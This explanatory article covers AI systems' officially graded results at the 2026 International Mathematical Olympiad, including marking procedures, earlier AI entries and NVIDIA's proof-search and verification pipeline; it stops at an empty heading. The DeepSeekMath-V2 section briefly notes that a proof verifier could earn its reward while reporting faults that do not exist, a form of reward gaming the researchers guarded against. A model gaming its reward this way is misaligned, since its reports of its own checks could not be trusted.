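# Chinese AI developers and the perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad

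## The Olympiad, its marking and earlier AI results

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, the telecoms and electronics maker Huawei and the social-media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), announced that their AI systems had scored 42 out of 42 on that month's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in Shanghai. Both said the Olympiad's own graders had marked the answers. The best AI systems at the previous Olympiad had scored 35, so the announcements raised the question of whether Chinese developers now match or even lead American ones in mathematical reasoning. How well the scores can answer that question depends on what a point at the IMO represents, who awards it, and under what conditions an AI system earns it.

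### The contest and its graders

The IMO is a yearly contest for pre-university students that began in 1959. Each country sends a team of up to six, but the contestants work alone. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), they sit two papers on consecutive days, with three problems and four and a half hours for each paper. They may use pens, rulers and compasses, but not books, calculators or computers. The problems have to be new. Countries propose them, a committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and a Jury of the team leaders picks the final six shortly before the exam. This novelty is a large part of the contest's appeal for testing AI, since a model that finished training before the exam cannot have memorised the solutions.

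IMO contestants submit proofs, whereas many other contests ask only for a final answer. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for example, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can do the marking. Some IMO problems also ask for a value, but contestants must prove that it is correct. In Problem 3 of 2026, two players divide a stick of length 1. The first marks up to *n* points on it, the second marks up to *n* more, and after the stick is cut at every mark they take turns claiming pieces. *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2026) shows that the largest share the first player can guarantee is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), which is two thirds when each player may mark one point. A contestant who gives this formula must still prove that the first player can always get that much and that the second player can always prevent the first from getting more.

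Each problem is marked in whole points from 0 to 7. Before the exam, the graders, whom the IMO calls coordinators, write a *marking scheme* for each problem, which sets out which steps of a proof earn which points. The Jury approves it. After the exam, the coordinators and each team's leaders read the team's scripts separately, then meet to agree on the scores. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the captain of that problem's coordinators, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury. To guard against home advantage, the leaders from the country that proposed a problem coordinate the host country's scripts for it. The regulations make no provision for AI entries.

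Evan Chen was a coordinator in both 2024 and 2025, and his account, *IMO 2024 and 2025* (Chen, 2025), shows how strict the marking is in practice. For a 2024 problem about a snail crossing a grid with hidden monsters, the coordinators first solved the problem themselves and classified every optimal strategy, so that they would know in advance what a correct script could look like. A first draft of the marking scheme still took them most of a day. Nearly every script's score depended on two ideas worth one point each, and most scores were 0, 1 or 7. On the problem Chen marked in 2025, the scheme was so harsh that the captain had to come over several times to assure a team leader that it really was that strict. Partial credit is scarce on such problems, and a 7 means that several readers, using a standard they had fixed beforehand, found no gap worth a point.

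Contestants sat the 2026 papers on 15 and 16 July at Shanghai High School. *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026), a notice from the Mathematical Association of America, reports 666 contestants from 117 countries, both records. Seven contestants scored 42, including three from China, two from the United States and one from Britain. China came first with 232 of a possible 252 points, according to results published by the IMO (2026). Gold medals required at least 29 points, silver 23 and bronze 16.

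The scores by problem show the difficulty of a perfect score better than the medals do. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) shows that the six British contestants lost only one point between them on Problems 1, 4 and 5. They scored 8 points out of 42 on Problem 3, 7 of them from one person, and 11 out of 42 on Problem 6. A strong student could win gold with four complete solutions and one more point, as one British contestant did, but a perfect 42 also required complete solutions to Problems 3 and 6, which stopped nearly all of the British team.

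The scores needed for medals also change from year to year. The Jury sets the boundaries after the marking, aiming to give medals to about half the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) counts 55 golds, 105 silvers and 189 bronzes in 2026. Gold needed 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 again in 2026. An AI system "at gold level" in one year may therefore have solved fewer problems than a system at silver level in another, so points are safer to compare.

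### What seven points require

Luxembourg proposed Problem 1 of 2026. In the official paper (IMO, 2026), a blackboard holds 2026 whole numbers greater than 1, with repeats allowed. In each move, Confucius chooses two numbers *m* and *n*, both greater than 1, from different places on the board. He replaces them with gcd(*m*, *n*), their greatest common divisor, and lcm(*m*, *n*)/gcd(*m*, *n*), their least common multiple divided by that divisor. He continues for as long as he can. Contestants have to prove that after finitely many moves exactly one number *M* greater than 1 remains, and that *M* is the same whatever moves he chose.

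If the board has only 12 and 18, their greatest common divisor is 6 and their least common multiple is 36, so the move leaves 6 and 36/6, which is also 6. The next move turns 6 and 6 into 6 and 1, which ends the game with *M* = 6. Confucius never has a choice of moves with two numbers, but he does if the board also has a 5. If he starts with 12 and 18, he gets to 6, 1 and 5 as before, and then 6 and 5 become 1 and 30. If he starts with 12 and 5 instead, they become 1 and 60. Then 60 and 18 become 6 and 30, which become 6 and 5, which become 1 and 30, so *M* is 30 either way.

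A few boards like this will convince most people that the claim is true, but they don't prove it for every board. For the first part, Chen's solution splits the moves into two kinds. If *m* and *n* have no common factor, the move produces a 1, and since no later move may touch a 1, this can happen at most 2026 times. If they do have a common factor, the product of all the numbers on the board falls. No move increases that product, and a positive whole number can't keep falling forever, so the game must stop. It can stop only when fewer than two numbers greater than 1 are left. A careful script also has to rule out a board of all 1s, which takes one more line. If both new numbers were 1, *m* and *n* would have a least common multiple of 1, which is impossible because both are greater than 1.

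The second part needs an idea. Fix a prime number *p* and look only at the exponent of *p* in each number on the board, meaning how many times *p* divides it. Suppose the exponents in *m* and *n* are *x* and *y*, with *x* no larger than *y*. The greatest common divisor then has exponent *x* and the least common multiple has exponent *y*, so the two new numbers have exponents *x* and *y* − *x*. Any whole number that divides both *x* and *y* also divides *x* and *y* − *x*, and the other way round, so

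gcd(*x*, *y* − *x*) = gcd(*x*, *y*).

The other exponents on the board do not change, so the greatest common divisor of all 2026 exponents stays the same throughout. At the end, every number except *M* is 1, which has exponent 0, so the exponent of *p* in *M* must equal that greatest common divisor. The same holds for every prime, so the starting board alone determines *M*. For 12 and 18, the exponents of 2 are 2 and 1, and the exponents of 3 are 1 and 2. Both pairs have greatest common divisor 1, which gives 2 × 3 = 6.

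This was one of the easy problems of 2026, and all six British and all six Chinese contestants got full marks on it. Even so, a grader has to follow the whole argument, which is slow work for people and was long an obstacle to training AI on proofs.

### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, avoided the obstacle in 2024 by having a computer check the proofs. Its AlphaProof system wrote *formal proofs*, which are written in a specialised language, here Lean, so that a computer can verify every step. The argument about the blackboard above is a *natural-language proof*, written in ordinary mathematical prose, which a human or another model has to read and judge. Formal proof removes the doubt about correctness, but it required manual work and long computation. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues,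 2025) explains that experts translated the 2024 problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof then spent two to three days on each of the three it solved. Where a problem asked for a value, a general-purpose language model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved most of them before it attempted a proof.

A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold. Two former IMO gold medallists, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions by the criteria used for students, according to Scientific American.

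Those days of calculation are an example of *test-time compute*, the computing a system uses to solve a problem, as opposed to the computing used to train it. It can greatly affect a score. Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaProof solved 33.2% of a collection of past IMO problems when it had two minutes per problem on one of Google's TPU chips. It solved 58.3% when it had the equivalent of 500 days per problem on one chip, most of it used to practise on variants of that problem.

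A year later, the problems no longer needed to be translated. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that a version of Google's Gemini model had worked from the official IMO 2025 problem statements and written its proofs in prose within the 4.5-hour limit. IMO coordinators gave the proofs 35 points, with full marks on the first five problems. OpenAI announced 35 points on the same five problems from an experimental model that had used no tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof for OpenAI, without the IMO's involvement, and a score counted only if all three agreed.

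The 2025 paper was badly suited to separating strong entrants. Chen thought the first five problems "surprisingly accessible" and the sixth brutal. The sixth was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and every column. Forty-five students tied on 35 points. Because no problem fell between Problems 5 and 6 in difficulty, the two equal scores could easily have come from systems of quite different strength.

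### The quarrel over grading and timing

OpenAI published its results on Saturday 19 July 2025 and Google published its own the following Monday, and people argued over whether OpenAI had upstaged the students. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), a commentary from that week, collects the competing accounts. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, wrote that his company had waited because the IMO Board had asked all AI laboratories to hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received due recognition. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, and it had. Brown added that the IMO had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean about two months earlier, but OpenAI had declined because it was working on natural-language proofs. Both accounts may be accurate, since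 companies that cooperated with the IMO met its representatives separately, without OpenAI. The graders still seem to have disapproved of OpenAI's conduct. A forum thread, *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, reports second-hand one coordinator's view that the Jury and coordinators found the early announcement "rude and inappropriate".

The complaint about grading matters more for interpreting later scores. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a 2025 grader describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate AI solutions on the spot. Such an evaluation lacks the confidential marking scheme, the input of leaders, and the discussion among coordinators that keeps marks consistent, which together give an IMO mark nearly all its meaning. A coordinator's check is therefore quite different from *official grading* in the useful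 sense, which means that the IMO's own graders applied the contest's marking schemes, as they did for Google DeepMind.

Even official grading covers only the text of the solutions. Luong and Lockhart write that the IMO confirmed their system's answers as complete and correct but did not review the system or the process behind them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, making the same reservation about the AI results in general and mentioning the amount of computing in particular.

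The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, has used a comparison with a human team to explain why test conditions matter. In his example, a team leader might give the students several days for each problem or rewrite the questions in a more convenient form. The leader might also let all six students work on a problem together, give them hints, and submit only the best of their six solutions. If they found no good solution, the team might withdraw without anyone hearing that it had taken part. The students would still have written every word, but a team that might struggle for bronze under exam conditions could reliably reach gold. AI systems have been given several similar advantages. The 2024 system had days of computing and experts to restate the problems. The 2025 Gemini model explored several solutions in parallel, and Google had given it a collection of good solutions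 to other problems and some general tips on the IMO.

According to the commentary that collects these exchanges, nearly all high-school students would still score zero with every one of those aids, so the achievement is real whatever the conditions. That is a fair reply, but the conditions do matter when comparing one model with another, as the commentary also acknowledges. Tao's list is therefore a reasonable set of questions to ask about any score used to compare Chinese and American developers.

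Many of the items on the list are part of what engineers call a *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, repeats its attempts, checks the drafts and picks what to submit. A good harness can raise a model's performance well above its unaided level. Huang and Yang built one that makes a model check and revise its own proofs, and tested it on the 2025 problems with models from three American companies. Their paper, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reports gold-medal performance. One of the three models, Grok-4, had scored only 11.9% in an earlier test. An IMO score depends on both the model and its harness, and further evidence is needed to tell how much each contributed.

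### Chinese developers before 2026

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, took part in IMO 2025 by official invitation. Its research arm, ByteDance Seed (2025), reported that the IMO certified a score of 30 points for its Seed Prover system. Like AlphaProof, Seed Prover worked in Lean, and it took three days. It solved Problems 2 to 5 and earned 2 points on Problem 1. In December, five months after the contest, its successor proved the first five problems in 16.5 hours, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025). Those proofs would have earned 35 points.

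DeepSeek produced the more consequential Chinese result of that year in November. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model to write natural-language proofs, which meant finding a way to mark them without Lean. The usual method had been to reward a model for a correct final answer, but a model can reach one through bad reasoning, and many proof problems have no final answer to check. The team instead used a *verifier*, a model that judges whether a candidate proof is correct. It lists any faults and then gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on that scale, and the team trained the verifier to match their scores.

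A verifier could receive its full reward for giving a proof the right score, even if the faults it reported did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They then used the improved verifier to train the model that writes the proofs, rewarding it partly for good proofs and partly for assessing them accurately. Under this scheme, the model receives a higher reward for reporting an error in its proof than for claiming the proof is correct, and the highest reward for fixing the error before submitting the proof.

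On the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs of a problem and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It then used the criticisms to rewrite the most promising proofs and repeated the cycle up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Using this method, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, the equivalent of 35 points. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It did less well on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with 73.8% of the points.

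This 35 is weaker evidence than Google DeepMind's because DeepSeek's own experts did the marking and the IMO problems had been public for four months. Unlike Google DeepMind's system, though, DeepSeekMath-V2 is an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download its weights, the numbers set during training, and run it on their own machines. Willison (2025) noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* that only proprietary models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had previously reached gold-level performance, whereas this one is a freely licensed download of 689 gigabytes. DeepSeekMath-V2 did not solve the tiling problem, and neither had the systems of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and ByteDance in July.

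## The officially graded entries of 2026

### Two announcements within twelve hours

The Chinese news site Caixun posted Huawei's announcement of its result at 22:33 on 21 July 2026, the day after the Olympiad closed. The headline, *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题* (Caixun, 2026), credits an "agent" with the world's first full marks on the IMO's problems. An agent here is a language model inside software that lets it work through a long task in steps and use tools. Huawei named its entry the Xiaoyi AI competition agent, after the assistant it calls Celia in English. According to the announcement, the IMO had specially invited the company, and the agent won gold with full marks after two days of competition and strict marking. Huawei presented the score as evidence of ability in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, and as a breakthrough in long reasoning, tool use and verification.

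NetEase's *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金* (2026) had reported Xiaohongshu's result by 10:06 the next morning. The company's entry was dots-note-3.0, a large language model from its AI laboratory, dots studio. Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (South China Morning Post, 2026) describes the model as the lightest in the dots3 family, which has two larger versions, jazz and aria. Dots-note-3.0 was still in beta, and the company promised to release it openly "in the near future".

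The news agency AFP quoted both companies that week. Huawei said that Celia had shown "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities" in several fields of mathematics. Xiaohongshu said that it had entered for the first time, that a perfect score was "extremely challenging", and that no large language model had ever achieved one "under the IMO's official judging process". AFP dates Huawei's statement to Wednesday 22 July, although the Caixun copy went up on Tuesday night. It gives no date for Xiaohongshu's statement. It is therefore unclear which company published first, but they probably published within hours of each other.

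### The IMO president's statement

Huawei's announcement quotes Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, in English: "The solutions from HUAWEI have achieved a perfect score of 42 points". Dolinar also offered congratulations and specified that the score was for the problems of the 67th IMO. In the quotation, he attributes the score to the solutions and does not comment on the agent that produced them. The phrase "gold medal" is Huawei's own.

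Dolinar had said more a year earlier, in a statement that Google DeepMind (2025) published with its own result. Dolinar confirmed 35 points, called that "a gold medal score" and reported that the graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. The lack of similar praise for the style of Huawei's proofs matters little, because seven points on every problem already implies that the graders found no gap in them.

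Dolinar does not seem to have made a comparable public statement about Xiaohongshu. The company told AFP that the solutions had gone to the IMO's organisers for grading, and dots studio later described the score as officially certified. Van Weelie (2026) repeated that description in August in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, while correcting the claim that the publicly released version of the model had earned the score. The public evidence for official grading comes from the company and is thinner than the evidence for Huawei. But the claim is probably true, because Xiaohongshu made it within two days of the closing ceremony and specifically named the IMO, which could easily have contradicted it.

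Huawei itself released Dolinar's comments about the company. The IMO's closing notice, *IMO 2026 Concludes in Shanghai* (2026), congratulates the contestants and thanks the coordinators but does not mention AI. The IMO's *News* page (2026) has no item on AI results either, though it runs to 24 July, with a story about two former contestants who had won Fields Medals. The students' marks are on the IMO's public scoreboard, but there seems to be no such list for the AI entries, so readers depend on what each company chose to publish.

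### Time limits, tools and human help

The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, AFP reported, and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu added that the rules prohibited human intervention during the test.

A third official entrant, the American chip maker NVIDIA, has published the length of that time limit. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two sessions of 4.5 hours with three problems each, the same as the students had. Huawei's mention of two days of competition fits this timetable. The organisers probably set every entrant the same time limit, although neither Chinese company appears to have said how long it had. The organisers supplied the problems in LaTeX, the typesetting format mathematicians use for papers, and NVIDIA's system returned proofs in ordinary prose.

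If the companies kept to these conditions, they gave up several of the advantages on Terence Tao's list, such as spending days on a problem, rewriting it in a more convenient form or offering a hint halfway through. That would make the 2026 scores easier to interpret than AlphaProof's silver in 2024.

The late handover of the problems protected the students, since no contestant could benefit from a leaked machine solution. It was less ideal as a test of AI, because a system that could search the internet might have found somebody else's idea. Contestants begin to discuss the problems as soon as they leave the room, and the American startup Axiom Math had posted computer-checked solutions to all six by 17 July, the day after the second paper. NVIDIA's system could not use the internet, according to Moshkov and colleagues, but AFP's summary of the conditions does not mention a rule on internet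 access. The risk is small if a system starts soon after the exam ends, but only a ban would remove it.

A limit of 4.5 hours is also much looser for a computer than for a student. Students have an average of 90 minutes for each of the session's three problems. NVIDIA's system worked on all three at once, so it could spend the full session on each. The company could also use as many chips as it had. Moshkov and colleagues estimate that the whole competition run took about 4,800 hours of GPU time, equivalent to one chip running for 200 days. The time limit therefore did little to equalise the computing available to the entrants.

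The entrants also differed in their use of tools. Huawei credited its agent's use of tools, and dots studio said its system had used them to evaluate and improve its proofs. NVIDIA's system used none. The organisers seem to have left this choice to the companies.

These arrangements were still an improvement on 2025, when, according to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, no formal agreements or regulations governed AI participation. *IMO 2025* (2025), an essay on the same contest, argued that such tests needed a controlled setting, with conditions set and published by an arbiter outside the AI companies. In 2026 the IMO apparently did act as the outside arbiter, at least for timing and marking, but it does not seem to have published the conditions, which are known mainly from the entrants and the press.

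### The other entrants

Three companies are known to have taken part officially in 2026. Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 42 points each, and NVIDIA scored 30, one point above the gold boundary. NVIDIA's score is a weak guide to how the best American AI compares with the Chinese entries. The strongest American models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and none of the three has a known official score for 2026. NVIDIA's main business is chips, and Moshkov and colleagues, who developed its entry, describe reproducibility as a central goal of their project. They started from the company's open-weight model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and released the specially trained versions along with their training data, code and submitted proofs.

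Google DeepMind and ByteDance both had official scores in 2025, but there appears to be no public record that either entered or declined to enter in 2026. OpenAI was publicly connected with the Shanghai contest as a sponsor. The notice *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners* (International Mathematical Olympiad, 2026) calls the company a "Diamond sponsor" of the IMO Association and announces a free one-year subscription for the students who won those prizes. It does not mention an OpenAI entry, and there seems to be no public record that the company entered or declined.

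A company may be silent because it wasn't invited, had other priorities, or entered and kept a disappointing score to itself. The last possibility troubled the 2025 coordinator, who observed in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that a student who scores zero on a problem still has that mark published. An AI company can apparently keep a poor result private. NVIDIA published a score 12 points short of perfect, along with the proofs that lost the points, but other companies may have been less forthcoming. Without a list of entrants, nobody outside the IMO can tell whether the two perfect scores came from a field of three or ten.

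The missing scores are poor evidence that the unscored models lack ability. In the same week, AFP reported an investor's unofficial test in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic also got 42 on the 2026 problems. The IMO did not award those marks, so they need separate scrutiny, but they are still a good reason not to treat NVIDIA's 30 as representative of American models.

### Whether the companies announced too early

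The IMO does not seem to have announced a waiting period for 2026, and the terms it gave entrants are not public. Readers can still check whether the two Chinese companies met the standards that people argued over in 2025.

Huawei and Xiaohongshu both waited until after the award ceremony, which was all OpenAI understood the IMO to have asked for in 2025. Huawei published about a day after the ceremony, and Xiaohongshu less than two days after. Huawei already had Dolinar's confirmation when it published, so it seems to have also met the stricter standard that Demis Hassabis described, which included expert verification. Xiaohongshu met it too, if its account of the grading is right. A longer embargo may have existed in private, but there is no public sign that either company broke one.

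Axiom Math posted its solutions three days before the closing ceremony, but outside the official process, so a condition on official entrants would not have applied to it.

### The claims to be first

Huawei and Xiaohongshu both claimed a first, Huawei for an agent and Xiaohongshu for a large language model under official judging, so the two claims are compatible. Zhong (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌*, an article for the technology site IT168, followed Huawei's wording and noted that the company had entered a system specialised for competitions rather than a general-purpose model.

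The achievements labelled "first agent" and "first model" are rather similar. In dots studio's own account, as van Weelie relays it, the perfect score came from a harness built around a branch of dots-note-3.0, which wrote proofs and then used tools to judge and improve them. That also fits the usual description of an agent, so the distinction carries less weight than it would if the model had worked unaided.

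Some reports nevertheless named a single company as the first to earn a perfect score. On the afternoon of 22 July, about four hours after NetEase had published Xiaohongshu's result, Zhong wrote that other companies had made progress but Huawei had been the first to reach full marks. That evening, some 22 hours after Huawei's announcement, Richard Chen named Xiaohongshu (RedNote) as the first. Three weeks later, Zimubang's *全球首个IMO满分AI* (2026) still called Xiaohongshu's entry the first AI to earn a perfect score under the IMO's official marking.

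QbitAI's *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金* (2026) made a more modest claim, that Xiaohongshu's model was the first from China to win an official IMO gold and the second in the world after Google's Gemini. ByteDance's 2025 result doesn't contradict this, because it scored 30 points and gold required 35 that year, but Huawei's announcement does, because it came out the night before.

The two companies are best described as jointly first under official grading. They faced the same Olympiad problems, and a few hours between press releases is no reason to rank them. In July 2025 remarks that Willison quotes, Hassabis described Google DeepMind as part of the "inaugural cohort" of AI developers with officially graded results, so there had been only one Olympiad before Shanghai at which an AI system could have earned an official 42.

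If entries without official grading are counted, Axiom Math published first, ahead of Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Its solutions were public by 17 July, four days before Huawei's announcement, and a computer had checked each one. A formal proof leaves even less doubt about correctness than a full seven points from a grader, but Axiom had no IMO score to report because no IMO grader had marked its work. It may not have been the first to solve all six problems. If Huawei and Xiaohongshu worked to the same timetable as NVIDIA, they had probably finished their proofs by the time Axiom posted its own.

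### What the official marks certify

An official score of 42 means that the IMO's graders read six solutions and gave each full marks under the contest's marking scheme. Developers who mark their own systems cannot offer the same assurance. For example, the models that checked the proofs from NVIDIA's system put its total at roughly 32 points at the end of the contest, and a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards reached about the same figure. The official graders gave it 30. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the whole difference to Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models gave credit for proofs that earned one point each from the human graders. They suspect that the models share a blind spot, which more judges of the same kind would not have exposed.

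NVIDIA left the system running after the deadline, and it found a better solution to Problem 6. A panel of independent mathematicians gave the new solution 4 points out of 7, which would have raised the total to 33. Because the panel did not have the IMO's marking scheme, Moshkov and colleagues keep its mark separate from the official 30. Other developers would do well to do the same, because people who see a score from outside experts in a headline can easily mistake it for an official one.

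It is less clear how closely the graders followed the students' procedure for AI entries. *IMO 2025* called that year's claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because not all the responsible officials had endorsed the process. Dolinar's statement largely answers this objection for Huawei, because a president who announces a score in effect endorses it. The statement does not specify how many coordinators read each script, or whether anyone stood in for the team leaders.

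The marks also do not reflect how many drafts a system discarded. NVIDIA's system made 384 attempts at each problem in its first round alone and submitted one proof per problem. The graders would have given the same proof the same marks if it had been the first attempt. NVIDIA itself published the number of attempts and its computing time. Dolinar said of the 2025 results that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", according to Scientific American, and no public statement suggests that it could in 2026.

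The difference between the 35 points of 2025 and the 42 of 2026 is not a reliable measure of a year's progress. *IMO 2025* warns that the exam changes so much from year to year that an exact comparison is practically impossible. The gold boundary fell by six points in 2026, which suggests that the problems were harder for the students. It does not show that gold was harder to win, as QbitAI concluded, because the Jury sets the boundary so that a roughly fixed share of students win gold. The lower boundary helps the Chinese companies' case, since it makes an unusually easy exam an unlikely explanation for their scores.

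The three official entries can be compared with one another because the contest's graders marked them all on the same problems. The two Chinese systems, from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each scored 12 points more than NVIDIA's. Both earned the maximum, so the scores do not show which of the two is stronger. The scores also do not show how much of the lead over NVIDIA came from better models and how much from tools, computing power or the design of the harness.

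## How the graded systems were built

The three companies with official scores have revealed very different amounts about their systems. NVIDIA has released almost everything another team would need to repeat its run, Xiaohongshu has described its system in a few sentences, and Huawei has said even less. As far as outsiders can tell, in all three systems a model drafted proofs, checked them and repaired the faulty ones. NVIDIA's entry scored the lowest, but only its documentation is detailed enough to follow that process from the problem statement to the submitted proof.

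### One model, three checkpoints

Moshkov and colleagues built NVIDIA's entry starting from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model uses only about 55 billion of them to process each *token*, a word or piece of a word. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the computation needed to run a large model.

NVIDIA used three *checkpoints*, or saved versions of the model. One was the unchanged public release. The team made another by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. Of the 414,890 examples, more than half were assessments of proofs, and one in seven was a first attempt at a proof. The rest showed how to repair a faulty proof or how to tell whether an assessment was reliable.

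The remaining checkpoint came from reinforcement learning. The public model wrote proofs, a judge scored them, and the training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team picked 9,597 problems that the model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. The model would have learned little from problems it always solved, and would have had no successes to reinforce on problems it never solved.

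### From 384 drafts to one proof

The system searched for a proof of each problem separately. In the first round, each of the three checkpoints received eight different instructions and wrote 16 proofs in response to each, for a total of 384 drafts for each problem. One instruction was to look for small intermediate claims that would make the problem easy, prove them all, and then assemble the solution. Others were to compare several routes or to look for counterexamples. The variety was meant to keep the drafts from all failing in the same way.

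The fine-tuned checkpoint and the reinforcement-trained checkpoint then each graded every draft eight times, without a reference solution. They used the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 as the verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments were 1. The first round for a single problem therefore required 384 × 16 = 6,144 judgments.

If no draft passed, the system took up to 16 of the best-ranked proofs and attached up to eight of the judges' criticisms to each. Each of the three checkpoints wrote four revisions of each proof, so a round could add up to 16 × 3 × 4 = 192 new drafts. The new drafts were marked in the same way and joined the old ones in the pool, so a good early draft was never lost. The search could run for eight rounds in all.

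A checkpoint stopped writing once one of its proofs had passed, but the others continued to the end of the round, so a problem could have up to three finalists. To choose between them, all three checkpoints marked each finalist 16 times on the IMO's 0-to-7 scale. The system submitted the proof with the highest average over its 48 marks, or the shorter one if two tied. If no proof had passed, it submitted the best-ranked one in the pool.

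This method uses a lot of compute to write six proofs, so the team tested whether it could use less. It ran the system on 30 olympiad-style problems, worth 210 points in total, and a jury of three American models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) marked the results. With 128 first-round drafts per problem from the reinforcement-trained checkpoint, the best-ranked proofs earned 135 points. Doubling the number of drafts raised the total only to 139. Spending about the same number of tokens on 64 drafts from the fine-tuned checkpoint instead raised it to 159. Repeated attempts by one model apparently get stuck at the same points, and a differently trained version of the model can get past some of them.

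Another way to save work was to give each first draft three quick judgments and keep only the top 32 for repair. When the team replayed old searches, it found that in 44% of the problems this would have discarded the draft that later led to an accepted proof. Human experts checked 14 of those proofs and found 13 fully correct. The other was for a problem that was missing assumptions.

### What the computing bought

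The published accounts for the competition run show that computing use was uneven across the six problems. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one chip, in this case NVIDIA's GB200.

| Problem | Official points | Round of the submitted proof | Tokens up to that proof | GPU-hours up to that proof | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.57 million | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 227 million | 479 | 670 |
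| 3 | 1 | 1 | 106 million | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 20.4 million | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 36.4 million | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 312 million | 613 | 1,246 |
| All | 30 | | 707 million | 1,464 | 4,785 |

The system found a proof of Problem 1 after 12 GPU-hours. It used 459 GPU-hours on that problem in total, mostly to finish the round in which it had already found the proof. Over the whole contest, it generated about 2.31 billion tokens and used 4,785 GPU-hours. Spread over two sessions of four and a half hours, that is an average of about 530 GPUs running at once.

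More time on those chips would probably not have brought NVIDIA level with the Chinese entries. The four proofs that earned full marks had passed the final panel within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions, and the other two submitted proofs within 100 minutes. In the nearly three hours that remained, the system found nothing it ranked higher. It found a better solution to Problem 6, which earned 4 unofficial points, only after 8 hours and 25 minutes of searching, having used 890 GPU-hours past the deadline. Its solution to Problem 3 never improved. This was only one run, but it suggests that NVIDIA lost the 12 points more because of its models or method than because of the amount of hardware.

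### How NVIDIA's verifiers went wrong

NVIDIA's verifiers put its total at roughly 32 points, while the graders gave it 30. Both totals include 28 points for Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the verifiers must have given the proofs of Problems 3 and 6 about four points between them, where the graders gave two. The system would have stopped searching on a problem once a proof won all 16 judgments, but both of these searches ran until the deadline. The error is therefore milder than it sounds, because the verifiers overrated two proofs that had already failed the system's test for acceptance.

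Moshkov and colleagues checked that test on 300 proofs from their development problems, counting a proof as correct if the jury of American models gave it 7. The rule of 16 unanimous judgments accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 out of 16 would have accepted 17% of the incorrect proofs and still rejected 59.4% of the correct ones. The team chose the strict rule because accepting an incorrect proof ends the search, whereas a correct proof that fails the test normally stays near the top of the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it at the end.

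Unanimity worked well mainly because the two verifying checkpoints made different mistakes. The fine-tuned checkpoint alone would have accepted eight of the incorrect proofs, but the reinforcement-trained one rejected six of those. Of the two still accepted, one had lost a single point over a formality. The other was worthless because it relied on a symmetry that the problem does not have, and a counterexample refutes its answer. All three checkpoints nevertheless gave it full marks in every one of their 24 judgments.

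The 1.1% figure probably makes the verifiers look more accurate than they are. The jury that supplied the "correct" marks also consisted of language models, and it overrated the contest proofs just as the verifiers had. No human graded all 300 proofs, so the rate excludes errors that every model missed.

Xiaohongshu's and Huawei's systems had no access to the marking scheme, so they had to identify complete proofs of Problems 3 and 6 among their own drafts. Their perfect scores are therefore evidence of good selection as well as good proof-writing, unless the models wrote correct proofs so reliably that selection hardly mattered. Neither company has published figures that would show which explanation is right.

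### DeepSeek's part in the American entry

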